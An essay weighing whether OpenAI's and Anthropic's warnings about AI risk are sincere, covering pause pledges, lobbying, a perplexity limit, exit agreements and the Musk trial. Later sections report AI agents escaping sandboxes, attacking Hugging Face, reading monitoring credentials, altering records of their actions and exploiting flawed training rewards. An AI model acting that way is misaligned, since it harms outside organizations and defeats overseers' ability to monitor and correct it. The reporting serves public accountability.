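Some employees have risked their own money. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. The company's exit papers would have barred him from criticizing it. He refused to sign, expecting to lose shares worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. After journalists reported this, OpenAI dropped its threat to take the shares, and he kept them. He had no product to sell by frightening people. His choice shows what one employee believed, but his chief executive may have believed something else.

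The companies have recently taken steps that put them at some disadvantage. In November 2026 OpenAI published a curve showing how well its successive models predict text, which competitors would like to have. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) thanked the company for sharing it "at a real cost to itself". OpenAI also says it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, after one of its agents escaped a test environment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports a training delay at Anthropic too.

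Anthropic also put the warning in its prospectus, telling investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). This is limited evidence that the company's leaders believe the warning, because lawyers fill prospectuses with everything that could go wrong. Shareholders are much more likely to sue over a risk the company left out than over one it exaggerated.

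The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic probably don't privately think the danger is imaginary. It is more plausible that they are insincere in a milder way, honestly believing in the danger but choosing to mention it when that helps them. Altman played the risk down in 2024 and 2025, when he wanted lighter rules, and returned to it in 2026, after one of his systems had escaped. He may also have changed his mind each time.

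### The case for building anyway

Newport's dilemma assumes that anyone who believes the warning must stop. The companies deny this and have repeatedly explained why. In 2023 Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief executive, president and chief scientist, wrote that superintelligence would greatly improve people's lives and that trying to prevent it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult". The cost of building it was falling every year and more people were trying, so they thought stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that declining to build deprives people of the benefits or leaves AI to authoritarian governments, but that building too fast is reckless. Anthropic wants a middle way, a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety.

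The full argument needs five premises:

1. The benefits are large enough to justify some risk.
2. If one company stopped, others would build the same systems.
3. The outcome is safer with a careful company at the front than without one.
4. The company stays careful while it competes.
5. It works for rules that bind everyone, since it can't slow the others down alone.

This argument compares the chance of catastrophe if a careful company builds AI with the chance if it stays out. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the chance is 12 per cent if the company takes part and 15 per cent if it doesn't. The company then makes everyone safer by building, even though it is helping to build something with a 12 per cent chance of killing them. If the chance without it were only 10 per cent, the company would be making things worse. Amodei makes a related point when he rejects the picture of AI as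 a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, because he thinks the odds depend on how people build it. An executive who announces a single figure for the chance of doom has given only one of the two estimates his argument requires. Nobody at these companies has published the other, the chance of catastrophe if their company had never existed.

Few critics dispute that the benefits could be enormous. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and delaying cures does lead to more deaths like his. Newport replies that companies can build revolutionary products without heading towards systems that might destroy humanity. If he is right, the prospect of cures justifies making better medical software but not risking superintelligence. That depends on a technical question, whether a system that cures most diseases has to be as capable as the one people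 fear. The people exposed to the risk, including those with no sick relative and no shares in the companies, have also not agreed to it.

The claim that others would build the same systems is partly circular, because OpenAI and Anthropic can each truthfully point to the other. This is a much better argument for agreeing to stop together than for carrying on. However, an agreement among American companies would not bind Chinese ones, which is the case Amodei's remark about authoritarian powers addresses. Whether outsiders could check on a wider agreement depends on how far training costs fall. The most capable models now need data centres that are hard to hide, but Altman and colleagues talk of surveillance because training may become cheaper.

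Even where the claim is true, many people don't accept it as an excuse. In the philosopher Bernard Williams's classic example from 1973, George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, is offered a job developing chemical weapons, which he abhors. If he refuses, the job will go to a keener man who will do the work faster. If only consequences matter, George should accept. Williams objected that George is responsible for his own actions in a way that he isn't for his replacement's. AI executives want the job, so in that respect their position is easier than George's.

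The history of OpenAI and Anthropic counts against the idea that a careful newcomer makes the race safer. Altman wanted OpenAI to exist so that Google wouldn't get there first. In 2021 seven OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, mainly, according to Nolan, because they thought OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough. The same reasoning thus produced two of the strongest competitors in the race. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

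One argument for building is that it gives a company influence over its competitors. Anthropic published a policy in 2023 tying its safeguards to its models' abilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within nine months. Anthropic might have had this influence as a research institute, but companies probably copy a competitor more readily than they copy a critic.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning it. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf argues that even if Amodei's concern is genuine, a company with that much to gain shouldn't decide how fast is too fast.

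### A limit without a number

If a company builds AI only because others would, it should welcome a limit that applies to all of them. On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman proposed one. They wrote that OpenAI would sooner go without superintelligence than let it take the future out of human hands, and that every leading company should be willing to promise the same. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes the proposal's two principles. The first is that limits on how far AI may exceed human ability can loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. The second is that a company should have to show it has enough safeguards before passing each threshold.

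They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which their chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the week before. A language model reads text one piece at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. Its loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, and its perplexity is *e* raised to the loss. A perplexity of 8 means the model's uncertainty is, on average, about the same as in a choice among eight equally likely pieces. Lower perplexity is better. OpenAI calls the measure its closest approximation to a model's IQ.

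Anthropic's chief science officer answered on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called Pachocki's article valuable, published Anthropic's own loss curve in return and offered to work on shared measures. He then explained why loss alone would make a poor limit. Companies train a model in two stages. In pretraining it learns to predict text, and in reinforcement learning they reward it for solving problems, writing code and behaving well. Loss measures only the first stage. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives the figures:

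| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's overall ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Almost the same as o1 | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan added that a company could adjust its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as able, at almost no cost. Such a limit might also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to give models unintended aims. In this technical argument about someone else's proposal, Anthropic also made an admission about its own practice. It has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks on which it trains its models, and it says there is evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan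 would also track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), who are outside researchers, came to a similar view in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They conclude that a perplexity limit would be good but worse than other ways of slowing down. They note that a company could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z, and that this model would score badly at predicting ordinary text. Pachocki had himself listed four difficulties, including progress after pretraining.

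The exchange is evidence against the idea that the warnings are only publicity, because a company seeking only publicity would not need to share a loss curve with competitors or argue about which stage of training a limit would miss. The exchange is less helpful for judging whether the companies are behaving well. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to one that didn't. So far their proposal has not required OpenAI to do anything differently. A company might agree on a measure first and leave the number until later because it is acting in good faith, or because it hopes no number will ever be set.

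### Asking for rules and fighting them

OpenAI's weakest premise is that it works for rules that bind everyone. Altman's position on regulation has swung back and forth since 2023. In April 2026 OpenAI published a 13-page paper of policy ideas, including audits and incident reporting. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, told Fortune (*Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, 2026) that the paper was a real improvement on earlier ones. But he also brought up Leading the Future, a political fund that supports candidates friendly to the AI industry. Brockman has been its biggest donor, and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, is considered a force behind it. Calvin hoped OpenAI would stop "attacking politicians pushing the very policies OpenAI is now endorsing".

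In November 2025 the fund had named its first target, Alex Bores, the New York legislator who later criticized OpenAI's lobbying. Bores had sponsored a state bill requiring the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The money was Brockman's own, and OpenAI can say it doesn't control how its president spends it. Still, the public record alone can confuse voters, because the fund's largest donor signed the November proposal for limits and Lehane wrote OpenAI's September call for mandatory national safety requirements.

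The consumer group Public Citizen made the charge more bluntly in August 2026. According to Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* (2026), it attacked the industry for warning of cyberattacks after blocking regulation. But AI companies differ on regulation. Anthropic endorsed California's AI transparency law in 2025 and gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that backs candidates in favour of AI safety rules. Critics of Anthropic complain about the rules it wants, as Trent does in worrying about a moat. That complaint is hard to combine with Public Citizen's, since a company can hardly please someone who objects both when it fights regulation and when it asks for it.

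OpenAI says it would prefer one federal law to fifty state laws. An outsider could test its support for rules by checking whether it has backed a specific bill despite some disadvantage to itself.

### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy contained the industry's clearest promise to stop. The company committed not to train or release models beyond certain levels of danger until it had suitable safeguards, and to pause if necessary. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped the commitment to pause even if other companies did not.

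Anthropic said that the science of testing had proved too uncertain to show clearly when a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had moved slowly, and that American politics had turned against regulation. It also said that one company could not meet some of the strictest security requirements without help from others, and that if a careful developer paused while its rivals carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Jared Kaplan told *Time* that stopping wouldn't help anyone. The company replaced its old promise with commitments to publish regular risk reports with outside review, to at least match its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if it thought that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

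These are serious reasons, and they follow from the premise that others would build anyway. But Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too. A promise to pause unilaterally is useful only if it holds when rivals don't pause, and Anthropic withdrew its promise as the danger it had described was getting closer. Someone who had trusted the company because of the old policy had good cause to feel let down. The withdrawal makes the premise that a careful company stays careful while it competes look weaker, but the training delay Amodei disclosed in November shows that Anthropic will still sometimes hold back.

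Anthropic made this change openly, publishing the new policy on its website and explaining it to a reporter. If it had kept the old promise in public and ignored it in private, a leak would have caused a scandal very like the tobacco industry's. Instead, the company drew some criticism in February, and attention faded until its critics revived the story nine months later.

### "Not a safe AI company"

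On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing "to build it first", of using its reputation for safety to court investors and the public, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) describes the statement's target as the gap between the company's branding and its conduct. Anthropic announced the February change to its pledges, so "quietly" is unfair there, but the rest of the statement relies on public facts and a judgement about them.

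The same non-profit had organized the extinction statement that Amodei signed in 2023. Three and a half years later it was collecting signatures against him, and it used his warning both times.

The signers don't agree about the danger. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks superintelligence would kill everyone. The psychologist Steven Pinker has long dismissed such fears. Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, leads a movement that wants AI to develop faster. They could all sign because the charge is inconsistency, and a person can see that someone's words and actions conflict without deciding whether the words are true. Some signers also have interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company.

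Anthropic's spokesperson told Nolan that the company had tried to show it was possible to build AI carefully and succeed commercially, and that it remained true to that vision. Investors seem to have been satisfied, or not to have minded. The share sale raised more than $81 billion, the most in history, and the statement passed 1,000 signatures within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. Over a hundred people protested outside the company's offices on the day, including Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned in September. The charge of hypocrisy, which rested wholly on public information, brought together an unusual set of people but did not visibly cost the company any money.

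However, this isn't enough to call the conduct reckless. Recklessness means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. Anthropic's statements show that it knows about the risk, so the dispute is over whether taking it is justified. An outsider can't settle that from essays. It would help to know whether managers ever slowed down because of a test result when no outsider was watching, and how they argued about it beforehand.

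### How a promise traps the person who made it

Scholars of international relations have studied what happens when governments profess principles they may not hold. In *The Community Trap* (2001), Frank Schimmelfennig asked why the European Union agreed to admit the poor countries of Central and Eastern Europe. Several members, such as France and Spain, expected to lose money or influence and preferred a looser association. But for decades the western countries had said their community was open to all European democracies and regretted that the Iron Curtain kept half the continent out. After 1989 the applicants and their supporters reminded them of this. The reluctant governments could not openly refuse without seeming to betray their stated principles, so they gave way, and eight of the applicants joined in 2004.

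Schimmelfennig called this rhetorical action, the strategic use of arguments about shared principles. It works on governments whether or not they are sincere, because their wish to keep looking like respectable members of the community traps them. So if Anthropic needs people to believe it is careful, critics can hold it to that standard without proving what Amodei really thinks.

Thomas Risse, Stephen Ropp and Kathryn Sikkink described a longer process in *The Power of Human Rights* (1999). At first, a government that tortures its opponents denies doing so and denies that outsiders have any right to ask. Under pressure it makes small concessions, perhaps releasing some prisoners or signing a treaty, because it believes it gives up little by doing so. Its critics can then ask why it isn't keeping the rule, without first having to establish that torture is wrong or that the rule applies. In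 some countries the rule eventually becomes law and then habit. The Soviet Union made such a concession in 1975 when it signed the Helsinki agreement, mostly to get its borders recognized. Dissidents in Moscow and Prague promptly set up groups to monitor the human rights promises in the same document.

Philip Morris followed these stages fairly closely. It denied the danger for decades and conceded it in 1999, and the next month health groups asked what the company was going to do about it. The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic admitted the danger without first denying it, so their critics began with the question that tobacco's critics had taken forty years to reach.

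Getting from concession to compliance is the hard part. In a second book, published in 2013, the three scholars and their colleagues acknowledged that many governments stay stuck between the two for a long time. Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui had found in 2005 that governments often ratified human rights treaties for show and didn't change their behavior, although they behaved better where citizens had strong links to international organizations. Compliance seems to depend on whether local people are able to hold the government to its promise.

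An AI executive's warning is also a poor trap by these standards, because an executive who says "This could kill everyone" hasn't promised to do anything. Anthropic's old pause commitment was a promise, and it gave critics their best leverage over the company. Anthropic escaped by changing the text, which the EU's members couldn't easily do with half a century of speeches and treaties. OpenAI's recent declarations fall in between. In September, OpenAI wrote that confidence in safety must "increasingly set the pace of AI progress". Critics can quote that at the next release, but "increasingly" leaves OpenAI a lot of discretion.

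It is also unclear whose good opinion the companies need. Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, so a rebuke from that community would once have made it hard to hire. Anthropic now has more than 5,000 staff and public shareholders, so such criticism may constrain it less than when it was small.

### More to work with than a denial?

An admission saves critics a lot of work, as Philip Morris's critics found in 1999. An AI executive who has said that his product might end the world can hardly ask legislators to wait for proof. Critics can also reuse his words. In September Amodei wrote that building AI too fast is "reckless", and in November the statement against his company used the same word. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* observes that the founders now seem baffled when people take them at their word.

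Denying the danger gives critics less to use at first but possibly more later, because once memos show that the company knew, anyone can understand that it lied. Admitting the danger avoids that exposure and lets a company answer its critics by agreeing with them. Altman can respond to almost any alarming story about AI by saying that this is why he has called for limits, and a reporter then has to explain what is missing from those limits.

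Critics also disagree about how to interpret AI companies' admissions of risk. The Center for AI Safety treats the warnings as true and wants Anthropic to act on them, while Newport considers them an abuse of the public and wants the companies to stop issuing them. He has asked the companies to behave like ordinary consumer businesses by explaining the benefits of their products and affirming that they don't intend to cause existential harm. Anthropic could do this without changing its AI systems. But if it did, and its researchers kept worrying in private, it would be hiding their concerns from the public, the sort of concealment that ruined the tobacco companies' reputation.

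## What could AI companies still be hiding?

A company can admit that its product is dangerous and still withhold most of what it knows about the danger. A surgeon who warns every patient that operations can be fatal is telling the truth, but his warning is misleading if his last three patients died and he doesn't mention it.

"This technology could kill everyone" also leaves out how likely the speaker thinks that is. An executive could say it truthfully whether he put the chance at one in a thousand or one in three, so a document revealing his estimate would be news even to someone who had heard and believed all the warnings. As with the redactions in risk reports, outsiders usually can't tell whether a company is withholding a detail for security or to avoid embarrassment.

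People inside the companies have said the gap exists. In June 2024, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", asking for better protection for staff who speak up, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Saunders, who had been a researcher at OpenAI for three years, reprinted the letter in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) for a Senate hearing that September.

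The signers noted that AI companies had acknowledged the risks, including human extinction. They wrote that the companies had "substantial non-public information" about what their systems could do, how well their safeguards worked and how likely various harms were. They said the companies had only weak duties to share any of this with governments and none to share it with the public.

The letter contains no examples, because the signers were bound by the confidentiality agreements they were complaining about. It is good evidence that well-placed people thought the companies were keeping important things back, but we can learn little from it about what those things were. Some examples have since come out through resignations, a lawsuit and several accidents.

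### Private estimates of the odds and the timing

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, wrote on X that he put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and that Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Hubinger was supporting a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned. If the risk were the same every year, 10 per cent over ten years would mean slightly more than 1 per cent a year.

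Hubinger volunteered this figure as his personal estimate. Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions about Coxon's resignation, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). Nothing public shows whether the company has an official estimate, or whether its senior managers would give a higher or lower number than Hubinger. Coxon has claimed that executives speak more mildly in public than in private, which would be a form of concealment if he is right.

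A leaked estimate would matter most if managers had used it to make a decision. An email from one pessimistic researcher would reveal little, because Anthropic is already well known to employ several pessimists. A memo in which managers put the chance of catastrophe from a particular model at 2 per cent and then approved its release would be much more damaging, though it might not contradict anything the company had said publicly. Anthropic's 2025 risk report called the risk from its released models "very low", but a company could use those words for one chance in a million or one in fifty, and most people would want to know which it meant.

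AI companies could also be hiding their forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. After leaving OpenAI, Saunders told senators that a system able to do most human jobs could plausibly arrive in as little as three years. In a hypothetical case, a company might plan its research around a date like this while assuring legislators that they had plenty of time. It would then be misleading them about how urgently they needed to act.

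### Models that the public never sees

Companies use and test models for weeks or months before releasing them, and some they never release. The public learned about one unreleased model through the July break-in at Hugging Face, which happened while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. That model, a research prototype that OpenAI had built only for its own use, led the intrusion. Another model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, later went on sale.

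OpenAI said that the models lacked "the same type of safeguards" it uses for its public products because it was still evaluating them. Testers sometimes need to remove safeguards to find out what a model can do, but this means that outsiders know least about the version with the fewest restraints.

Other internal models have also gotten loose. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the day before OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, it disclosed that it had shut down another model used inside the company. OpenAI had realized that the model had escaped its sandbox, the closed-off environment meant to contain it. In April, Anthropic had disclosed that an internal version of its Mythos model gained access it was not supposed to have. The company found out when the model emailed one of its researchers.

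An anonymous OpenAI employee told Booth that "related incidents have been happening for a while". The employee also said that OpenAI carefully monitors agents working on its internal coding platform, but by default does not monitor the separate system where it runs models under evaluation. If that is correct, OpenAI was watching its models less closely during tests meant to reveal dangerous abilities.

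OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for rating how dangerous a model's abilities are and deciding what safeguards it needs. In a letter to Altman on 2 September, Democratic congressman Greg Casar (2026) asked how OpenAI had rated the models in the attack and whether the required safeguards were in place before the test began. He had asked the same thing in August and received no answer. If OpenAI rated the prototype as highly dangerous and ran the test without the required safeguards, it broke its own published rules, but nobody outside the company can currently say whether it did.

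Outsiders also know little about how well companies protect unreleased models from theft. Saunders testified that OpenAI publicly claimed to take security seriously but did not prioritize it internally. He said that for long periods, security holes would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. He expected OpenAI to reply that it was improving, but doubted it would be ready in time.

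### How long the incidents took to come out

OpenAI has published more about the Hugging Face attack than any AI company had previously published about an accident, so outsiders can reconstruct who knew what and when. The dates below come from Casar's letter, Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

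| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents first got past the barrier that was supposed to keep them off the internet |
| Late May | An OpenAI team noticed agents using the internet without permission, and one using an improvised message board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alarm, and on-call staff decided that the test could go on |
| 5 July | OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity again |
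| 8–13 July | Agents carried out the main attack |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an unidentified AI agent had attacked it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI said so publicly |

OpenAI told the public that its agents had attacked Hugging Face a day after it found out. It hadn't been concealing the attack before then, because it hadn't noticed it. This failure of monitoring may be more alarming than a cover-up, but people are likely to judge the two differently.

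The events of late May are harder to excuse. Someone at OpenAI had seen agents going where they were not supposed to go, but the public heard nothing about it until August. TNW's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* notes that OpenAI has not explained whom the team told, if anyone. It also raises the question of who authorized the evaluations that restarted on 8 July. According to Axios, OpenAI conceded in its own report on the attack that it could have reacted sooner to some of the early signs.

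Details came out slowly after the first announcement. Fortune (2026) reported that Brockman avoided journalists' questions on 23 July because OpenAI was still investigating, and that the company promised to publish a technical report after its review. Staff presented at a security conference in early August. The 37-page report followed on 26 August, along with a 91-page analysis by two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research.

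The attack was much bigger than it first sounded. About 1,200 agents exchanged some 70,000 messages, and around 700 joined the attack. Agents also got into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring.

OpenAI also reported that in some training runs it had unintentionally rewarded models that completed a task by exploiting a flaw, which can teach a model to do it again. This is closer to an admission that the company helped cause the danger than anything in the executives' essays.

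The independent analysis had limits. METR thanked OpenAI for about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning and called this an excellent precedent, but Casar complained of "hand-picked investigators" with six days of supervised access. Forlini says OpenAI asked the investigators to study the period from 7 to 13 July, while Casar says the period began on 26 June. Either way, they could not investigate the first escapes in May, and TechSpot notes that OpenAI's response to the attack was also outside their scope.

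OpenAI has not released the agents' logs, the instructions it gave them or a count of earlier escapes. Casar also asked about reports that monitoring systems were disconnected during earlier tests. He says no OpenAI document has confirmed or denied those reports. A deliberate disconnection would be far more serious than a missed alarm, but so far it is only an allegation.

OpenAI may not know everything that outsiders want to find out. Some agents altered the records of what they had done, and the investigators, who used AI to help read the transcripts, said they could not rule out errors. Unlike a cigarette company, which always knew what it had put in its cigarettes, an AI company can honestly be unsure what its product did.

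After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three in which its models had broken into other organizations' systems. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reports that the earliest dated from April and that Anthropic published its findings on 30 July. Two of the organizations told Anthropic they hadn't noticed the break-ins.

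Anthropic could probably have said nothing about those two break-ins, so publishing them counts in its favour. But it looked for them only after a competitor's accident was in the news, and for about three months nobody knew that its model had broken into a real organization. It did not name the victims. Meta also said after the Hugging Face attack that its models had hacked real systems during testing. We don't know how many companies have not looked, or have looked and kept quiet. Booth reports that American law did not require OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face attack.

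### Safety checks skipped, rushed or overruled

The best evidence that a leader bypassed a safety check came out because Elon Musk sued OpenAI. Musk, who had helped found the company as a non-profit, filed the case in 2024 against OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft, accusing them of abandoning OpenAI's charitable mission. The trial took place in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024, testified under oath by video that Altman had once told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviews safety before release, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. The Verge's report, copied by techyes, says she had asked Jason Kwon, who had been the company's general counsel, about this. When asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she said he had not.

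Altman took the stand the following week. Musk's side challenged his honesty with testimony from Murati and other former colleagues, and he answered, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). He may have misunderstood what the lawyers told him. Accounts of the testimony also don't make clear whether the board eventually reviewed the model. If it did, he tried to skip a check and failed, which is less serious than releasing an unchecked model. Murati called her criticism "completely management related" and had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive in 2023.

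The evidence of rushed safety testing is weaker. In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had hurried the safety testing of GPT-4o to meet a launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. Five senators then asked the company for details of its safety practices, according to DailyAI's *Senate probes OpenAI's safety and governance after whistleblower claims* (2024). Saunders testified two months later that OpenAI had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor".

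OpenAI's own report documents another case, the alarm on 27 June 2026. On-call staff looked at the evidence and let the test continue. That was a bad decision, but they could knowingly accept the danger only if they recognized it, and nothing published shows that they understood what the agents might do next. A record of someone plainly warning them that the agents might attack another company would be evidence that they did.

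No public document shows a company releasing a model after a test found that it could cause a catastrophe, and such a document may not exist. Tests of abilities like weapons design rarely give a clear pass or fail, so an overruled warning would more likely look like colleagues disagreeing about an ambiguous result.

### The computing power that the safety team never got

OpenAI made an unusually specific safety promise in July 2023. It announced a new team, Superalignment, to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people, and committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this work. Compute is the processing power that AI researchers need to train and run models.

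Less than a year later OpenAI disbanded the team. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said it had never received anything close to 20 per cent. Senior managers had also routinely refused its requests for extra capacity. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, said publicly when he resigned that his researchers had been "struggling for compute". According to Tech Brew, the *New Yorker* later put the share at about 1 or 2 per cent, on the company's oldest hardware.

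The pledge was vague. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team how to calculate the share. It could have meant 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year for four years, or almost nothing until the fourth year. If OpenAI meant to spread it evenly, the team should have had about 4 per cent by the time it closed, so 1 or 2 per cent would fall well short. If almost nothing was due until the fourth year, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise in May 2024, but it had closed the team the promise was for.

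The words "to date" also fixed the amount at 20 per cent of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. That amount would shrink as a share of the company's total as it bought more chips, yet OpenAI apparently still didn't provide it.

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. Altman and Brockman thanked Leike for his work and wrote that the company needed to "keep elevating" its safety work to match the stakes of each model. When the *New Yorker* asked in 2026 to speak to researchers working on existential safety, an OpenAI representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing."

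Most of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Ilya Sutskever, the team's other leader, voted to fire Altman and lost his influence once Altman returned. One source said it had been bad from the start. If most of them are right, the team may have lost out in a power struggle. The other source's account suggests that managers never took the pledge seriously. The quarterly budgets and refused requests would help show which explanation is right, but OpenAI has not published them.

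### Staff who objected and staff who couldn't

OpenAI routinely gave departing employees the exit papers that Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign. The papers barred them from criticizing the company for life, and anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose all vested equity (shares already earned). Senator Warren and Congresswoman Trahan (2024) described the terms in a letter to Altman. According to Kahn, employees could not even acknowledge that the clause existed. Secret terms like these help keep other information hidden because they silence the people most likely to reveal it.

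*Vox* revealed it in May 2024. Altman wrote that he was "genuinely embarrassed", that he had not known about the provision and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. *Vox* then published company documents with similar terms and his signature. He may have signed them without reading them closely, as chief executives often do. OpenAI later released former employees from the ban.

The right-to-warn letter followed two weeks later. Its signers asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to set up a way to raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organization. They also asked for a culture of open criticism, and no retaliation against people who went public after other routes had failed. OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was crucial and that it already had an anonymous hotline. That summer a group of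 whistleblowers sent a letter complaining about the company's agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator. Senator Chuck Grassley obtained a copy and wrote to OpenAI that the agreements might be stopping employees from telling regulators things they had a legal right to report.

Nobody knows how many people signed and kept quiet, or what they would have said. Some of the dissent inside OpenAI has become public anyway. In April 2026 the *New Yorker* described private memos about Altman that Sutskever and Dario Amodei wrote while they still worked there. One of Sutskever's memos opens with a list of patterns he saw in Altman's behaviour, starting with "Lying". Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the magazine's description of the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".

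Both men now run competing companies, but they wrote the memos before that. Sutskever said in 2023 that he deeply regretted his part in firing Altman. The memos, as reported, are mostly about whether colleagues could trust Altman. They would be more relevant to catastrophic risk if they recorded specific safety warnings and what he did about them.

Another former board member, Shivon Zilis, testified at the trial that the board had "voiced extreme concern" that OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022 without telling the board first, according to The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* lists the use of GPT-4 in India among the warning signs that led the board to fire Altman in 2023. The board was supposed to be able to stop the company if it became dangerous, and it could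 hardly do that if it heard about releases afterwards.

Most of these examples come from OpenAI, but that doesn't prove it hides more than its competitors. More may have come out about OpenAI because a wealthy co-founder sued it, its board broke up publicly, and several of its researchers resigned in protest. No court has yet made Anthropic or Google DeepMind disclose internal files in the same way.

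### What people write when they think nobody is reading

Discovery in Musk's lawsuit produced emails, text messages and entries from Brockman's diary. In September 2017, Zilis told Musk that Brockman wanted to continue with OpenAI's non-profit structure. Two months later, Brockman wrote in a private note that he didn't want to say they were committed to it, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". A b-corp is a business that commits itself to social goals as well as profit.

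Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers quoted the note in January 2026 when she let the fraud claims go to trial, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026). Musk's lawyer said her ruling confirmed there was substantial evidence of "knowingly false assurances". OpenAI called the lawsuit baseless and part of a pattern of harassment. At trial, its lawyers argued that Musk himself had supported creating a for-profit arm.

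The note looks terrible in a headline because it contains the word "lie". The full text could have been written by a man who was about to mislead a donor or by one who was trying not to. At least on paper, he was refusing to make a promise he thought he might break. The tobacco lawyer's memo about selling an addictive drug was not ambiguous in this way.

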